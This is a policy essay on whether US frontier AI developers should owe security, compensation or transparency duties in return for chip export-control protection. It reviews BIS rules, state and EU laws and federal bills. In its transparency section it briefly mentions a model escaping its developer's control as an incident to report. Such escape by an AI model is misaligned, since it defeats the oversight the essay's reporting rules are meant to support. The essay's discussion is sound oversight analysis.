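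Developers may spend too little on security unless they are required to spend more, because a theft would also hurt other people. A frontier model is among the most valuable things its developer owns, so the company already has a strong reason to protect it, but that reason reflects only its own losses. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and the rest of the country $9 billion. A $300 million security program that makes theft 10 percentage points less likely would save the developer $100 million on average, so the company won't buy it, even though it would save the country as a whole $1 billion. These figures are invented, but the gap between private and public losses is the usual reason for requiring companies to take precautions.

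A theft might also do less damage if Chinese developers are only a few months behind and can already learn from American models through distillation. This is a good reason for any security duty to cover distillation. Theft would still do harm, because someone who has the model itself can remove its safeguards and run it without restrictions.

The argument also applies to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes its model gives China everything a thief could take. To be consistent, the government would have to stop American companies from publishing models as capable as the ones it wants them to guard. IFP partly accepts this, since it would secure models with dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biology and support open publication of the rest. The companies that signed Nvidia's letter in July would probably object to a broad version of this rule.

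The government could also put security conditions on chipmakers, which want its permission to export. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lowering the number of less powerful chips that one foreign company can receive each year without a license. Chips with features that help prevent smuggling or misuse would keep the current limit. Nvidia could then choose between adding these features and exporting fewer chips.

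Of the four arguments, the case for better security is most closely connected to the controls, and it doesn't depend on developers having gained anything from them. But it supports only a duty to improve security, not to pay money or offer the public free access. It also limits transparency, since a detailed public account of a developer's defenses would help thieves, though the developer could show that account to the government or an independent reviewer.

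### Paying the companies that lose

Bloomfield and Gordon want the government to pay companies affected by export controls. They think the controls now work as a tax on the companies that keep America ahead, and that this makes the policy unstable.

They contrast today's export controls with those of the Cold War. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and for the first four years of semiconductor production, NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers. Companies that lost Soviet sales had a better customer in the US government and did not want to upset it. By 2024 the government's share of research and development spending had fallen to 19 percent. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. The companies now fight the controls, so the government tightens them and then gives way, and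 China stocks up whenever they are loose.

Bloomfield and Gordon want stricter controls together with tax credits for the industries the controls hurt. The credits would give companies less reason to lobby against the controls and would make up for some of the lost incentive to do research.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the Census Bureau, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also found that after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, American companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods there. This is evidence that controls reduce exporters' sales, but it is a poor guide to how much they cost Nvidia, because Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill.

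Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing Chinese customers may not reduce output while factories are running at full capacity, but they argue that companies plan their research years ahead and invest more when they expect a larger market. They also admit there is "some force" to the complaint that the credits would be a handout to the richest companies in the world. They propose designing the credits to reward research spending rather than just add to profits.

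The proposal fits chip companies much better than model developers. Anthropic doesn't lose sales in China because of chip controls, since it doesn't offer Claude there. It buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it is more likely to have gained from the controls than lost. A credit for lost sales would give it nothing for chip controls, and a credit for every AI company would pay it for sales it hadn't lost.

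Unlike chip controls, controls on the models themselves can stop developers from selling their products. Bloomfield and Gordon point out that the June 2026 order stopped sales of Anthropic's newest models everywhere, including at home. If the government did this regularly, developers would have a real claim to compensation. A fair scheme would presumably subtract what they gained from chip controls, but nobody knows how to measure that gain. A tax credit would also be of little immediate use to a developer without taxable profits, unless the government paid it in cash.

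If Congress did create such credits, Mazzucato and Rodrik's theory would apply to them directly, because the government would be giving companies a benefit it could withhold. The government could require companies to improve their security or publish test results to qualify. Requiring only more research would not count as a condition under Mazzucato and Rodrik's definition, because the credit already pays for that.

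### Risk or size as the reason for a duty

Others would regulate frontier developers whether or not they had received protection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose special rules for large frontier companies because their work may create new and serious risks. Dean Ball later worked on the order promoting American AI exports, so this view is not limited to people who dislike the industry.

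Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies to cover using a measure such as yearly spending on AI research or compute. Earlier proposals set a limit on the computation used to train a single model, but that approach can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below the usual limit, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming because it spent more time on each answer. A company's total spending is easier to measure, and a limit based on it is harder to avoid. Rules that apply to a whole company rather than to each product are also common in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

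They leave open how strict the rules should be. For now, the rules would mainly be meant to help the government and the public find out how dangerous the technology is, and disclosure is well suited to that.

The choice between protection and risk makes a practical difference:

| Case | If protection is the reason | If risk is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The government lets China buy any American chip | The duty ends or shrinks | The duty continues |
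| A startup gains from cheaper chips but trains only small models | It owes something | It owes nothing special |
| A Chinese frontier developer serves American customers | It owes nothing, because the controls hurt it | It owes the same as an American developer |
| A frontier developer competes mainly with other Americans | It owes little | It owes the full duty |

Risk is a more sensible basis for safety rules than protection in each case. The government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip a few months after banning them. If developers' duties had depended on the ban, they would have started and ended with it, even though the models were no safer in August than in April. Basing duties on risk also avoids having to estimate the value of the protection.

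Spending is only a rough guide to danger, however. A small company with a very efficient method could build something dangerous and escape the rules. A Chinese developer that publishes its model and has no American office would be hard to reach, even if the law covered it. The danger of a company's models is a good reason to require tests, security and disclosure, but not to give the public a share of its profits. Anyone who wants profit-sharing needs the return argument, or a general case for taxing large companies more heavily.

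### Whether duties would spend the lead

Opponents of new duties think they are too risky while China is close behind. NetChoice, an industry group, made a similar complaint about antitrust enforcement under Biden in *Lina Khan's FTC Played Right into China's Hands*, saying that regulators had weakened America's most successful technology companies just as Chinese competition was growing. On this view, after working hard to hold China back, the government would be foolish to slow down American companies as well.

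Duties also tend to accumulate. Alexander accepts that each rule might add 10 percent to training costs instead of 1 percent, and that there might eventually be ten rules. Ten rules that each add 1 percent would raise costs by about 10 percent and reduce a sevenfold advantage to 6.3-fold. If each rule added 10 percent, costs would be 2.6 times as high and the advantage would fall to 2.7-fold. On the assumption behind the table above, that would use up about half of the lead.

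Some laws could slow the adoption of AI without making training more expensive. Alexander is much more worried about laws that cover the users of AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination every year. A frontier developer can hire lawyers, but a small company might decide not to use AI. He thinks China's best chance is to put slightly worse models to use faster, in factories and drones, so slower adoption could matter more than a few days lost in training.

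But safety rules could also help America stay ahead. Alexander argues that better security makes models harder for Chinese spies to steal, and that location trackers on chips would make smuggling harder. Modest rules now might also prevent an accident that would lead the government to impose much heavier ones.

AI Now adds that companies have used competition with China to argue against a federal privacy law, antitrust reform and an AI accountability bill. This is a reason to be suspicious when they make that argument again, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about the current lead.

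The comparison with chip exports is harder for some opponents to answer. Alexander cites Institute for Progress forecasts that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued as before. Allowing sales of a reduced version of Nvidia's best chips would cut the ratio to about two. That would shrink the lead far more than any safety rule Congress is likely to pass. Yet some people who call such rules a gift to China, including David Sacks, have also wanted to sell China more chips.

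Sacks's position may be consistent, because he thinks America wins when the world uses its chips. But someone who would trade part of the compute lead for market share can't treat the loss of a few more days as a decisive objection to safety testing. Amodei wants the lead partly because it gives developers time for caution. Congress could address the worry about accumulating burdens by giving each new duty an expiry date and making developers report how much money and time it took.

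## Where the law allows conditions to be attached

Export control law gives a government only limited power to impose duties on frontier AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand promises from Nvidia when Nvidia applies for a license to sell chips in China. But a developer that benefits when BIS refuses such a license holds no license of its own that BIS could attach duties to or threaten to revoke.

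BIS can sometimes attach conditions that affect companies other than the applicant. It can require Nvidia to obtain promises from a Chinese customer, because the customer is a party to the export. Requiring Nvidia to obtain promises from Anthropic before selling chips to Alibaba would be much harder to defend, since Anthropic has no part in that sale.

Most of BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision on the Diffusion Rule by GAO, the congressional auditor, describes the act as a way to protect national security and support foreign policy and economic objectives. The act lets the president, mainly through the Commerce Department, regulate exports and certain high-risk activities of Americans. Training a model in Texas and selling access to it in Ohio is not an export, so to put a duty on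 a developer, the government has to find something the developer itself wants to export or rely on another law.

### Licenses for exporting models

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have brought developers into the licensing system by requiring a license to send the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models anywhere in the world. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed.

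A developer based in the United States or one of 18 allies could avoid the license by storing the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards. These covered chip and data protection, AI-specific cybersecurity, and staff vetting, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Anthropic, for example, could have stored Claude's weights in a sufficiently secure Japanese data center without a license. BIS would normally have refused a license to a company based outside the United States and these allies.

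However, a developer could have avoided the duty by keeping its weights in the United States and serving foreign customers over the internet. BIS has long held that this is not an export if the customers can't download the software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A developer could also have published its weights, because the rule exempted open models. It even exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a powerful open model from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot could have freed some American models from the requirement.

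Any condition on a model license must serve the purposes of the export statute. Protecting weights from theft plainly does, and giving the government the results of tests for dangerous abilities probably does too. A duty to share profits or offer free access to universities would not, unless BIS could explain how it made the export safer.

### Exceptions for cloud companies

The Diffusion Rule also required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but it would have let cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country apply for a single approval to build data centers abroad, instead of applying country by country.

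In return, they had to meet detailed standards for ownership, staff, cybersecurity, shipping and the disposal of old hardware. Twice a year they had to account for all the chips at each site. BIS would also consider whether they had stopped depending on Chinese companies for advanced chips and network equipment. They needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold outside the allied group.

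BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the location limits. An approved company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it had a million chips, it could have put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, including no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. The aim was to keep the computing power for training frontier models in friendly countries.

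These conditions would have applied to Microsoft and Amazon more directly than to Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power. Google would have had to meet them as a cloud company and also protect its own models. If one company owned the chips and another ran the data center, both needed approval, so a developer operating its own site abroad would have needed approval even if another company owned the chips.

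### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). After GAO's decision in May, the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still face penalties because the government has five years to bring a case, although they could argue that they had relied on the 2025 announcement.

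BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricted chip rental. The repeal removed the control on model weights, the country quotas and the approval program for data centers, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS now has no general license for model weights to which it could attach a duty. To impose one, it would have to write a new rule or send an is-informed letter to a particular developer.

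Cloud companies still have an exemption, with much lighter conditions. In the five countries where the November rule requires licenses for advanced chips, American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS could also require the cloud companies to meet security standards. Microsoft and Google would have good reason to accept, because the exemption gives them an advantage over foreign competitors. Supporters of such a condition can propose it in public comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

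### The H200 policy

The H200 policy of January 2026 shows how much BIS can require of a chip exporter. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify that it meets a series of conditions before BIS will drop the presumption of denial. The policy covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

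BIS says it will check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The last column of the table gives possible methods.

| Condition | What it protects | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exports do not delay American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips | American buyers' place in the queue | Compare order books with delivery dates |
| Exports do not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users | Future American supply | Examine the exporter's contracts with TSMC and ask which production lines can switch |
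| China and Macau receive no more than half as much processing power as American users, counted separately for each chip | The American lead in computing power | Compare sales records with customs data |
| The buyer has no prohibited military users, screens its customers and names its remote users in China and seven other places | National security, by preventing military use and unauthorized rental | Inspect the data center and its customer records |
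| An independent American laboratory tests each shipment | The limits on chip performance | Repeat the tests on a sample |

The cap is the easiest condition to calculate. Suppose American users have received 2 million H200s since the chip went on sale, and China has received 600,000. China's limit is half the American total, or 1 million, so new licenses could cover another 400,000. If American buyers then switched entirely to newer chips, the limit would stop rising. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have a limit of zero, because it would have no American sales. If the nearly 900,000 chips that Commerce has approved for China were all H200s, American users must have received at least 1.8 million.

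Testing is also fairly easy to verify. The laboratory must be American, do the work in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It chooses a sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time. But the tests only confirm how powerful the chips are, which is probably not the main thing an exporter would be tempted to hide.

The foundry condition is much harder to check, because it depends on what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. Nvidia and its critics disagree about whether the H200 and newer chips compete for capacity, and an audit of past production wouldn't settle that disagreement.

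Customer checks depend heavily on what a Chinese buyer tells Nvidia and on how carefully BIS examines the answers. The New York Times found that Commerce had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and only 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes each. That seems very little for documents describing the security of a foreign data center and the customers who use it. Official paperwork estimates are often rough, but together with the news reports, this one suggests that BIS applies the conditions less strictly than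 they are written.

Under the policy, a Chinese cloud company also needs BIS's approval to give the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the application. American developers benefit from the supply conditions but have no corresponding duty to protect their own weights.

BIS could change this without giving developers a license. It could rewrite the supply test so that Nvidia had to put American orders first only if the buyers met a security standard. Developers would then have to meet that standard to get priority over Chinese buyers. This would connect the duty to the benefit more closely than the other uses of export control law, though it would matter only while chips were scarce. BIS would also need a simpler standard for universities and startups, or the test would push them further down the queue.

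### Security features in return for easier exports

The rebuilding.tech proposal by Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, would favor chips with security features under a Diffusion Rule exception for small orders. The exception let a foreign company receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A smuggler could set up several shell companies and use the exception for each. Burga would reduce the limit to about 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, except for chips that BIS had certified as secure. A smuggler would then need 85 shell companies instead of 10 to get 17,000 ordinary chips.

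Nvidia could earn the certificate by adding location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but BIS would then know that it had stopped reporting. Faking locations on a large scale would be difficult, because the smuggler might have to extract a secret key from every chip.

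A chipmaker could instead make its chips less useful for prohibited work, for example by slowing them down when an operating license expires. In either case, it would have to show that the feature was hard to remove and report any evidence that someone had removed it. BIS lacks the staff to test every design, so Burga would make chipmakers pay for the evidence and have other agencies help judge it.

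The proposal would tighten the controls overall, since secure chips would only keep the limit they already had. It also needs revising, because the November repeal removed the exception. A similar exchange could still work in Malaysia or Singapore, where non-American companies now need a license for every advanced chip. If BIS promised to approve certified chips there, chipmakers would get looser controls in return for better security.

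### Whether developers could make the same exchange

Burga's proposal works because chipmakers want foreign sales, which BIS can restrict. Developers also want foreign sales, but they can make most of them from American servers without a license. BIS would have to restrict something developers need before it could offer to lift the restriction.

Overseas data centers are the best place to attach conditions. American developers have reason to use them because electricity is short at home and models respond faster when they run near customers. BIS could require a license to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, then exempt developers that passed an independent security review. This would resemble the Diffusion Rule, except that an outside reviewer would check whether a developer met the standard.

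Burga cites a precedent that may suit developers even better than chipmakers. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it well enough. The large American cloud companies adopted the standard because customers wanted to move data abroad without applying for licenses. Model weights are also data, but encryption mainly protects them in storage and transit, and a developer has to make them usable to run the model. An exemption for weights would therefore need to cover the computers and staff with access to them, which are harder to check than a chip's location.

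A developer might reasonably object that the government had just taken away its freedom to export and was now demanding something in return for restoring it. The objection is stronger when the condition is unrelated to the export. A security review addresses a risk that arises when weights leave the country, whereas a profit-sharing requirement would use the license as leverage to obtain something else.

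### Purchasing, federal support and legislation

Government contracts can put duties on developers whether or not they export anything. These duties bind only companies that want federal business, so a developer with enough private customers can decline the contracts. An agency can set requirements for what it buys, and the president can set wider purchasing policy under a 1949 law meant to make procurement economical and efficient. Duties set under that law must serve that purpose but don't have to concern national security. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

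The power has limits. When President Biden used the 1949 law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts ruled against him. An agency could probably insist on a security test for a model it was buying, but it would have a weaker legal case for making the developer publish test results for every model the developer sold to anyone.

Federal support for data centers could also carry conditions. An order Biden signed in January 2025 offered federal land for AI data centers and required developers using it to assess the national security implications of the models they built there. Trump revoked the order six months later. An agency needs authority from Congress to spend money or lease land, and its conditions have to fit the purpose of the program, though they need not relate to national security. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government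 could not use funding to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for.

The condition also has to reach the developer, which may not be the company that receives the benefit. If Amazon gets the land and Anthropic rents the computing power, Anthropic has no duty unless the agency makes Amazon pass it on. Officials must also follow the proper procedure. GAO has treated a notice inviting applications for federal funds as a final rule that must go to Congress. StateScoop reported that GAO later found the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had skipped this step when it changed the rules of a broadband grant program, so the changes could be legally ineffective.

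An act of Congress could apply to every large developer selling models across state lines, whether or not it exported anything or took federal money. Congress can regulate commerce for almost any ordinary public purpose, so the duty would not have to relate to national security. The main limits are constitutional, such as the First Amendment's protection against forced speech and the Fifth Amendment's rule against taking property without compensation. Of these routes, only legislation would let the government say openly that developers owe a duty because they benefit from refused chip sales. Congress could also make the duty end when the chip controls end.

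### Comparing the routes

| Route | Reach | Speed | Durability | Exposure to court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model export licenses | Developers sending controlled weights abroad | Fast once BIS agrees on a rule | Low, because BIS can repeal the rule | Low for security duties, high for unrelated ones |
| Exceptions for cloud companies | Companies building data centers abroad | Fast, since an exemption already exists | Low, for the same reason | Low for security duties |
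| Government purchasing | Developers that sell to the government | Months, or longer for existing contracts | Until the contract ends or the policy changes | Low for the product bought, higher for the whole company |
| Federal support for data centers | Recipients and companies to which they pass on the duty | Moderate with existing land or money, slow without it | Usually as long as the agreement | Low for duties tied to the project |
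| Act of Congress | All developers the act covers | Slow | High | Mostly constitutional |

BIS can act quickly because the export statute exempts its rules from the usual notice and comment period. Its H200 policy took effect on January 15, 2026, the day it was published. But the exemption doesn't help if officials disagree, as the withdrawn replacement for the Diffusion Rule suggests.

BIS can also suspend its rules quickly. In September 2025 it published a rule extending its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and Federal Register (2025) records that BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10. A duty that depends on BIS could be suspended in the same way during trade talks with China.

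Companies have few ways to challenge an ordinary export rule in court, because the export statute exempts BIS from most judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. They can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The argument that BIS exceeded its powers would be strong against a broad duty on developers. The statute lets BIS take other actions necessary to carry it out, but in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. Such general language would probably not allow BIS to make OpenAI share its profits.

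To better protect model weights, BIS could start by adding a security standard to its new exemption for American cloud companies. That standard would not cover developers that keep their models in the United States. Congress would have to pass a law to impose a duty on those developers, or to impose one that had little to do with security.

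## Transparency requirements

Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union has similar rules, and members of Congress have proposed a national version. These laws and bills apply to developers based on the size of their models or businesses, and none depends on export controls. A transparency condition attached to export-control protection would have to add to these requirements, and some of the most useful additions could also help Chinese competitors.

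### What developers could disclose

Safety plans should be public. A plan specifies which dangerous abilities a developer tests for, what results would make it hold back a model, and who makes that decision. These are promises, so outsiders need to be able to check whether the developer keeps them. Publishing a plan also reveals few secrets, and the United States would probably be better off if a Chinese developer copied Anthropic's.

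Test results are harder to disclose because some of them are dangerous. The public can safely learn whether a model reached a danger threshold and who ran the test. But the prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen, or a list of the steps it got right, would help a terrorist. The developer should give those to the government, which has weapons experts with security clearances, and to an independent reviewer who can say whether the public summary is fair.

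A developer should report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model escaping the developer's control, to the government within days, so that officials can privately warn other developers who may have the same weakness. The public should be told once the developer has fixed the problem. Anonymized annual totals are a poor substitute, because there are so few leading developers that the report would have to be very vague to hide which one had an incident.

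Developers should give details of their security measures only to the government or a reviewer, since publishing them would help thieves. The public can still learn which standard the developer had to meet and whether it passed.

The government needs exact figures for training compute to know which developers are above a legal threshold and whether chip controls are working. The public mostly needs to know that a model is above the threshold. With a precise figure and the model's test scores, a competitor could work out how efficient the developer's methods are. Outsiders already estimate these figures, so publishing them would probably do only modest harm.

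Models that a developer uses internally before release are the hardest case for transparency requirements. Such a model can already speed up research, act on the company's own systems or be stolen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI progress looks faster when unreleased models are counted too. The government should get regular reports on these models, a reviewer should have direct access to them, and the public should get a summary of the risks.

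### State and European laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the state laws. It applies to developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. These companies must publish a safety plan and a report on each new model. Every three months they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

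New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The final version has lower fines and no third-party audits, and it charges large developers for the cost of oversight (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It is still tougher than California's law on incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

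Illinois then required the audits that New York had dropped. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. However, the auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer that promises little will find the audit easy to pass.

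The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It must also document its training compute and give this information to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't have to publish it.

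| Law or proposal | Who it covers | Deadline for serious incidents | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
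| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits a year later |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, with some exceptions | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 |
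| June 2 executive order | Developers that volunteer | None | None | Signed June 2, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

The state fines are tiny relative to the developers' revenue. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 18 minutes. The European fine for the same company could reach $900 million. The state laws therefore rely mostly on developers' fear of bad publicity or of losing customers who care about safety.

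### Federal review and federal bills

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release, so that officials can look for national security risks. The order expressly creates no mandatory license or clearance, according to Pillsbury. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

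The government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has voluntary agreements with major developers to check their models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The June order protects secrets well by making the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. But a developer with something to hide can decline testing, and the public has no right to the results.

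Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and risk reports and to hire a licensed reviewer to check their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also block state laws on the subject for three years. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

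In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three levels:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit and register with the department, naming its main owners.
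- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed reviewer that reports at least every six months.

The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its plan, while the licensed reviewer would judge whether the plan and the safeguards were good enough. This would fix the main weakness of the Illinois law, but the reviewer's standard is very hard to apply. The reviewer has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, because the expected harm is $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 20, because the expected harm is $50 billion. No existing test can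 reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

Both of the bill's higher levels require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would escape the safety plan, the audit and the quarterly reports on internal models, even though it might have the most powerful unreleased model. The Commerce Department could raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

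The FRONTIER Act would override the three state laws by barring states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model for an initial 45 days if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would have until January 2028 to publish their plans, so Congress would need to keep the state duties in force until the federal ones began.

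### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei called on June 10, 2026, for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the proposed testing to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. On June 12, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

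Under a disclosure law, a developer can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Mandatory testing would let the government stop the release, but the government would have to decide what counts as passing. Aviation regulators can require that airliners be able to keep flying after one engine fails, because engineers agree on what safe flight involves and how to test for it. AI testers have no such agreement about models. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a similar federal proposal by OpenAI and found that the proposal specified its override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would need.

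A test just before release can also come too late, because by then the developer may have used the model for months and someone may already have stolen it. Amodei's proposal would work better combined with the FRONTIER Act's reviews of internal use, which don't depend on a release date.

Mandatory testing is easier to reconcile with export controls than broad publication is, because a government tester can examine a model without telling competitors how the developer made it. But the tester would become a valuable target for spies. If the government required access to the weights of every frontier model, its computers would need to be at least as secure as the developers'.

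### What a duty tied to protection would add

All the duties in the table depend on compute, revenue, spending or the developer's own choice, so none would change if the chip controls ended. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a large Chinese developer with customers there could have the same duties as Anthropic, though New York would find it harder to enforce them against that developer.

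Since these laws already deal with danger, a duty based on protection should ask for information about the protection itself. It could require a developer to disclose:

- how many advanced chips it bought or rented, at what price, and how long it waited for them
- how far ahead of the best Chinese model it thinks it is, counting its unreleased models
- how long it spent testing each model before using it internally and before releasing it
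- what it asked the government to do about foreign competitors

Data on prices and delivery times would help show how much the controls are worth to developers, which nobody can measure well now. This information is commercially sensitive, so developers should report it to BIS, which could publish averages. With three companies in the average, each could still estimate what the others paid, so BIS might need to include cloud companies or publish only a broad range.

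One of the main arguments for protecting American developers is that a lead over China gives them time to be careful, and the testing times could be used to check it. If the lead grew by three months but testing took no longer, the developers were using the time for something else. The testing times could be public, since a competitor would learn very little from the number of weeks a developer spent on testing.

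Lobbying requests could also be public. Federal lobbying reports already list the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. A short statement of what a company had asked for would have settled much of the July dispute over a ban on Chinese models.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a similar rule, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report quarterly on their training, security and safety tests. BIS based it on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey companies about industrial capacity, so the requirement would have applied even if a developer never sought an export license. BIS never finalized the rule. A revised version could collect the figures on chips and the lead, and expire with the chip controls.

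### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The conflict between disclosure and protection became a practical problem in November 2026, when the nonprofit METR published its findings on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

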